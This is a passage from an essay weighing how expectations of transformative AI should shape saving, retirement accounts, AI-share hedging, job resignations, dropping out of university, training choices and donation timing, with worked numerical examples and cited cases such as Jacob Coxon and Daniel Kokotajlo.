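Allison Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg, thinks people will need savings even if AI goes well. In a column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, she argues that if AI behaves like railways or electricity, growth will be decent but not fast enough to make up for how little Americans save. If it does much more and cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. She also expects carers' wages to rise, because she doubts that robots can replace human company. A person who planned for 20 years of retirement and lives ten years longer needs 50% more money, if the money earns no interest and yearly costs stay the same. But those costs would fall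 if AI made most goods nearly free, and Schrager doesn't really deal with that possibility. Her argument is stronger if progress is gradual than if AI brings the abundance Musk describes.

The forum post *Rational retirement plans* defends a view close to Musk's. It argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years, and that nobody should save for anything further away. It also argues that income above about $200,000 a year adds little to happiness, and that AI will make things so cheap that a tiny income will buy the same life. Commenters replied that more income seems to keep making people happier, though by less and less, and that people want money for more than their own comfort. One imagined a former middle-class saver founding a utopia for others. Another suggested that for a few years AI might be able to cure ageing while clinics could treat only some patients, with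 the wealthy near the front of the queue, so savings could keep a person alive long enough to enjoy the abundance.

These replies are speculative, but so is the prediction that money will lose all its value. The more practical argument for saving is that people can use the money long before retirement, for retraining, moving house or a year without pay. Uncertainty about the next 20 years is a reason to have a reserve, even for someone who doesn't expect to need it at 70.

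### AI shares as insurance

A worker who fears losing her wages to AI might protect herself by owning shares in the companies that will profit from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how well this works. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline, the tests and the preface, and AI agents wrote the rest. He warns in the preface that one of the paper's three propositions, about when households would want to block AI altogether, is wrong as written. The results on share prices don't depend on that proposition.

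In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the ordinary household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all listed companies' dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Total dividends also grow by 50%, so AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs. AI shares therefore work like insurance, because they pay most when households are short of money.

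Investors have to pay for this protection. Chen finds that if the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. An investor with $1,000 therefore gets about $38 a year from AI shares or $75 from the others. After a singularity, those dividends would rise to $121 and $90. By choosing AI shares, she gives up half her dividends until a singularity happens and gets about a third more afterward. That is a poor bargain for anyone who isn't seriously worried about losing her income.

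The insurance is also incomplete. In the model, much of the gain from AI goes to founders and early investors, whose shares ordinary households can't buy. Anthropic's listing in November opened one of the largest of these companies to the public, but OpenAI is still private, and nobody can buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. Shares also don't directly replace a salary. The possibility of extinction weakens the insurance further, because investors wouldn't survive to collect the dividends. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, instead of twice as much.

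AI shares have another weakness as a pension, which Chen's model leaves out. They are likely to do worst if AI disappoints, which is when most people will need an ordinary pension. Schrager describes such a case, in which the data centres don't pay for themselves and the stock market takes years to recover. A worker who had put all her savings into AI shares would keep her job but lose much of her retirement money. One student who replied to Denkenberger planned to buy AI shares as soon as he had anything to invest, and expected thousandfold returns during a singularity. Denkenberger thought the idea sounded reasonable but advised some diversification, which looks too mild after the falls in AI shares in July and October 2026.

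Taxes could protect people much better than owning stocks. Chen gives an example in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share of it shrinks to a twentieth, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the consumption of AI's owners would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had at the start, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. Whether people will need savings after AI takes most jobs therefore depends heavily on what governments do. Savers have little control over that, which is a reason not to count on such a tax.

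### Locked accounts and matched contributions

People who expect a short future often avoid retirement accounts because they don't want to lock up their money. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman says he thinks this is usually a mistake, at least in the United States. He compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), which employees fund with after-tax income. Growth in a Roth 401(k) is tax-free, but withdrawing it before age 59½ incurs penalties.

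The restrictions are looser than they sound. According to Kaufman, savers can move the money to a Roth IRA, a similar account outside work, and withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, they can also withdraw the growth in some circumstances, such as when they face hardship or take the money as a series of regular payments. But some of these options require the employer's permission or are open only to people who have left the company. Kaufman doesn't recommend the account for money needed soon, such as a house deposit.

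Retirement accounts also protect savings during the kind of financial trouble that AI might cause. Kaufman writes that a bankrupt person can keep roughly the first $1.5 million in these accounts, and that most means tests ignore them. Someone who lost her job to AI might be able to claim benefits without first spending her retirement savings. A person who loses a lawsuit can keep a 401(k) but not an IRA, so moving money from a 401(k) to an IRA for easier access gives up some of this protection.

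Employer matching is the strongest practical reason to keep paying in. Many American employers add money of their own when an employee contributes. Suppose a woman pays 22% tax on her income and a further 10% penalty on early withdrawals. She puts $100 of untaxed pay into a traditional 401(k), and her employer adds $100. If she withdraws all of it early, she keeps $136, compared with $78 if she had taken the $100 as pay. She comes out ahead as long as her employer adds at least 15 cents for each dollar, even if she is sure she will never retire. She may have to stay in the job for some years before the employer's money is hers, so the gain is less certain for someone who expects the world to end very soon.

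A person with short timelines can therefore follow Denkenberger's rule for most of her savings and still take the full match, which he also lists as an exception. Whether to save beyond the match depends more on how likely she is to need the money in old age. One commenter on *Rational retirement plans* suggested that people who keep investing choose an earlier retirement date for their pension fund. Many funds move customers' money into safer assets as that date approaches, so a 20-year-old who expects superintelligence in 2043 could pick the fund for people retiring in 2040 instead of 2075.

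### What savers actually do

Very few people seem to have stopped saving because of AI, but the evidence is poor. After Musk's podcast, Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop. Of the roughly 200 who answered, 6%, or about a dozen people, said they would let AI take care of the future, while 94% said they would stick to their savings plans. Readers of a business newsletter probably have more savings than most people, and these readers chose whether to answer. Because the question was about trust in AI, readers who expected extinction had no obvious way to say so.

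People on forums where short timelines are common don't all behave like Soares. Kaufman says he sometimes meets people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect AI to change everything, although many of them still save in ordinary accounts. On 18 November 2026, Annapurna asked on LessWrong whether anyone had stopped saving, cut their working hours or hurried to do things they had always wanted to do. The first two people to reply argued against it, and Ustice said he was being more careful with money because he expected a strange few years. Two replies are very weak evidence of how common either choice is, and people who have stopped saving may not want to announce it.

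The best survey evidence is about fear of losing a job to AI, not about when people expect transformative AI to arrive. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey of American households from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after the researchers adjusted for income, age, education and several other factors. Economists usually expect the opposite, that people who fear losing their income will save more while they still have it.

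This doesn't show that fear of AI makes people give up on the future. The worried workers may already have been short of money, or have expected to lose their jobs soon and have nothing to save. Rising prices seem to have mattered more. Workers who could afford less than the year before were much more likely to expect to save less, and once the researchers accounted for this, the link with worry about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. The worried group was also small, at 116 of 1,356 workers.

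The question's wording limits what we can learn from the answers about pensions. It defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who planned to put more into a share fund could have answered that she would save less. Respondents were also describing their plans for one year, which may differ from what they went on to do. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi used a measure closer to retirement saving, the amount that workers in Luxembourg pay into voluntary pension plans. But they too asked about threats to people's jobs and tasks, not about when AI might transform the world or end it.

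Figures for total saving also can't show whether some people have stopped saving for retirement because of AI, since a few thousand people stopping wouldn't visibly change them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automatic enrollment tax fears and the 401k surge* reports record-high retirement saving rates in data from the investment company Fidelity, but employers increasingly enrol staff automatically, and workers have other worries, such as the future of state pensions.

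No representative survey or experiment appears to have asked people when they expect transformative AI and then tracked what they saved. Such a study would also have to ask what they think will happen to them afterwards. Someone who expects to die in 2032 has a reason to stop saving, while someone who expects to be unemployed that year has a reason to save as much as they can. If there were equal numbers of both, their average savings might not change.

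## Jobs, degrees and donations

Someone who stops paying into a pension can start again a few years later at a moderate cost. Other people have made bigger changes because of what they expect from AI, such as leaving well-paid jobs or university courses, or giving money away sooner. They can undo only some of these decisions. Journalists choose the most striking cases, so news reports can't show how common such decisions are.

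### Jacob Coxon's shares

On 8 September 2026, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. In an interview with Axios, published in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left before any of his shares vested and so no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. His shares would have begun to vest around 8 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nobody has published what his would have been worth.

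Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards AI that improves itself. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to corners being cut. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned.

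Short timelines explain why he left, but not why he left two months before he would have received the shares. Even someone who expected a catastrophe in 2028 could have waited nine weeks. Leaving without the shares made him more credible, because nobody could accuse him of promoting Anthropic to make himself rich.

That advantage was incomplete because he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given them up. Coxon agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he would have donated the proceeds if he had thought it would change anything, and that he hasn't disclosed how many shares he owns. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name.

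The promise may not produce any money for a long time. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Coxon told AFP, the news agency that wrote the report, that self-improving AI could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of that year. Unless he can sell privately before the listing, the charities might not receive his money until around the time he thinks the danger could arrive.

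He can reverse the resignation more easily than he can recover the shares. At Stanford he said that he might go back and that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. Other people with similar fears have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% unless governments regulate more strictly or the companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. A person's estimate of the danger is therefore a poor guide to whether they will resign, because that also depends on whether they think they can reduce the danger from inside the company.

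### Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. The paperwork and his conversations with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested shares within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, according to his statement in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

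TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the shares at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found them hard to value, but guessed that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He gave that estimate in a forum discussion where the user simeon_c had suggested that donors reward him for refusing to sign. If both figures are right, refusing would have left the family with about $350,000 at most.

In May 2024, after Vox reported on the clause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never used it and that he hadn't known about it, as Hannah Getahun reported for Business Insider. Kokotajlo confirmed the same month that he still had his vested shares, so accounts that say he gave up $2 million are wrong. His refusal to sign is still good evidence of how much he valued being able to speak, because he didn't know then that he would keep the shares. Coxon's loss was more certain, because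 he left before he had any right to his.

Neither case reveals much about the person's timeline. Kokotajlo said in his statement that "reasonable minds can disagree" about whether AGI would come soon, and gave OpenAI's behavior as the reason for his decision. He could have refused for the same reason if he had expected AGI in 2045. A short timeline does make it easier to give up the money, since he would have had fewer years to use it, but someone who simply disliked being silenced might have done the same.

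Forum users debated whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing the agreement and donating the $2 million. One replied that a person who had agreed not to criticise a leading AI company shouldn't run an AI safety organisation or work on AI policy, and that Kokotajlo was likely to do one or the other. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. A lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI would have made it awkward to publish *AI 2027* a year later and to comment on the company's conduct afterwards.

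Users also disagreed about how to help others who faced the same choice. Compensating them would make it easier to refuse, but donors would have to pay for each new case. One user preferred to fund a lawsuit, because a single ruling against the clause could protect everyone who left.

Speaking out remained risky for current employees. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

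### Students who leave university

In August 2025, Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AGI. Alice Blair left MIT because she was afraid that AGI might kill her before she could graduate, and found work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control deceptive AI. His brother, his roommate and his girlfriend also took leave from Harvard and went to work at OpenAI. Nikola Jurković, who had recently graduated from Harvard, argued that if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at university takes up one of the few years they have left to work.

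Students may leave university because they expect extinction, unemployment or a brief chance to join an AI company, but these reasons support different decisions. A student who expects to die before 2030 has little use for a degree or for an ordinary job's pension and promotion prospects. She may want to spend the time trying to prevent the catastrophe, as Blair did, or with her family. A student who expects AI to take most jobs has a weaker reason to leave, because AI could also take the job she leaves for. Her degree would lose its financial value only if AI stopped graduates from earning more than other people. A student who wants to join an AI company while there is still time needs a job offer, which most students don't have.

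Evidence about young workers makes the second fear more reasonable. In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Others blame higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, which came at about the same time. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firms, since a struggling firm should cut back in every kind of job. This helps, but firms under pressure may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

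Even if AI caused the whole decline, that wouldn't be a good reason to drop out, though it would be a better reason to choose a different subject. A 20-year-old who leaves university has to compete without a degree for the same scarce junior jobs, or for others that pay less.

Suppose a four-year degree costs a student $200,000 in fees and lost pay, then earns her an extra $10,000 a year for 40 years. For simplicity, this example ignores interest. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have made the degree worthless by the time she graduates. The table also shows what happens if there is a 3% chance each year after that of AI making it worthless.

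| Chance that AI makes the degree worthless | Expected extra pay | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $200,000 gain |
| 30% by graduation, none afterwards | $280,000 | $80,000 gain |
| None by graduation, then 3% a year | $228,000 | $28,000 gain |
| 30% by graduation, then 3% a year | $159,000 | $41,000 loss |

The 30% chance that AGI arrives before graduation isn't enough by itself to make the degree a bad investment; it would have to exceed 50%. The small chance in each later year lowers the expected return more, because most of the extra pay comes decades after graduation. A student who worries only about whether AGI will arrive before she graduates therefore ignores the larger part of the risk. She also has to consider what the degree is worth to her apart from money, and whether she would enjoy the four years.

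The time left in the course matters even more. A student with one year left has already paid three-quarters of the cost. If an unfinished degree is worth nothing to employers, the last $50,000 buys the whole benefit, which is worth $159,000 even in the bottom row. She should nearly always finish unless she has an exceptional offer.

Taking leave is much safer than dropping out. If AI changes little and the student returns after a year, she loses about $10,000, because she earns a graduate's pay for one year fewer. If she never returns, she loses the full $200,000 gain in the top row. A student tempted to leave would therefore benefit from first finding out how long the university will keep her place.

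### Whether to train or start work

80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that published Benjamin Todd's forecast, decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Like the students, people who want to do that work have to choose between starting now with the skills they have and spending years learning to do it better.

Suppose a woman has 30 working years ahead of her, and her work is useful only until transformative AI arrives. Training delays her start but makes her more productive every year afterwards. The table shows how much more productive she must become for the training to be worthwhile.

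| Chance of transformative AI | Gain needed from two years' training | Gain needed from four years' training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 15% |
| 10% a year for four years, then 3% a year | 13% | 27% |
| 25% every year | 78% | 216% |

The middle row uses the forecaster from the first section, who gives transformative AI about a one-in-three chance of arriving within four years. She should still do a four-year doctorate if it would make her at least 27% more productive, which seems a modest requirement for someone who wants to do research. But if the chance of arrival were 25% a year, the doctorate would have to more than triple her output, and she should probably start work at once. Short timelines justify skipping training only when the forecaster is confident in them.

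Coxon's plans fit the bottom row. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down. His conclusion depends on when he expects powerful AI to arrive, since somebody with his experience could do a great deal of research if it took another fifteen years.

The calculation assumes that her work is equally valuable every year, but earlier or later work could be worth more. Toby Ord's point about the advantage of early work on AI safety favours starting now. But if the most important work comes in the last year or two before transformative AI, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, she should care less about how many years she works and more about being skilled and well placed by then. A two-year course might then be worth taking even if she expects AI in four years.

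Some choices work reasonably well in all three rows. A course that lasts a few months takes up little of her time, even if AI arrives soon. A junior job in the field gives her training and useful work at once. General skills, such as managing people or explaining technical evidence to officials, would keep some of their value if AI progressed slowly and her interests changed. It is harder to justify moving to a new country for a narrow job that depends on one company's plans for 2027, unless she is confident about the date or could easily move back.

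### When to give money away

Donors face a similar problem, except that money can grow while they wait. Suppose a donor has $1 million, expects a return of 5% a year after inflation, and thinks there is a 34% chance that transformative AI will arrive within four years and make money for AI safety useless. If she waits four years, her $1 million grows to about $1.2 million, but the chance that it comes too late reduces its expected value to about $800,000. Waiting makes sense only if each dollar will do at least 25% more good in four years than it does now. If she puts the chance at 60%, each dollar has to do about twice as much good. Greg Colbourn relied on this reasoning when he made his bet to raise money for PauseAI.

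A dollar donated later could do more good, because donors will know more about which projects work. Organisations can also use only so much money at once. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charitable money is hard to put to use. A research group that doubled its budget in a month would have to hire people faster than it could assess or train them.

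However, small donors have a new reason not to wait, because much richer ones are about to arrive. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in November's share sale. Nan Ransohoff, who works at Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount people intend to give. Even a small part of this could easily pay for the best existing AI safety projects. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, where Kaufman went to work, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. One thousandth of $37 billion would cover that grant. A donor who gives $10,000 now may help a project that nobody else will fund this year, while the same gift in 2028 might only replace money that a billionaire would have given.

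But the new money hasn't arrived. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money's value also depends on AI share prices, which fell sharply twice in 2026. If Anthropic's shares halved before the founders sold, the donations they have promised would be worth $56 billion. Charities that depend on AI wealth would then lose income at the same time, so those that can should keep enough in reserve to pay their staff for a year or so. Reserves matter most if AI disappoints, because donors would have less money and the charities would have more years of work ahead.

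The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to give more urgently than earlier generations because they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. He notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. One of Anthropic's co-founders planned to make a donation within weeks of the listing. A donation made that soon would be better evidence of urgency than a pledge.

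The promises leave the donors room to change their minds. Jack Clark, another co-founder, has about $23.3 billion after the listing, so his 80% would come to roughly $18.6 billion. But his pledge is revocable, according to *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026). He can withdraw it if he later finds a better use for the money, or if the shares collapse. That makes the pledge less useful to a charity deciding this winter whether to hire ten researchers, because it can't pay their salaries with a promise. The charity could start work if Clark made the gift now, but he couldn't take the money back.
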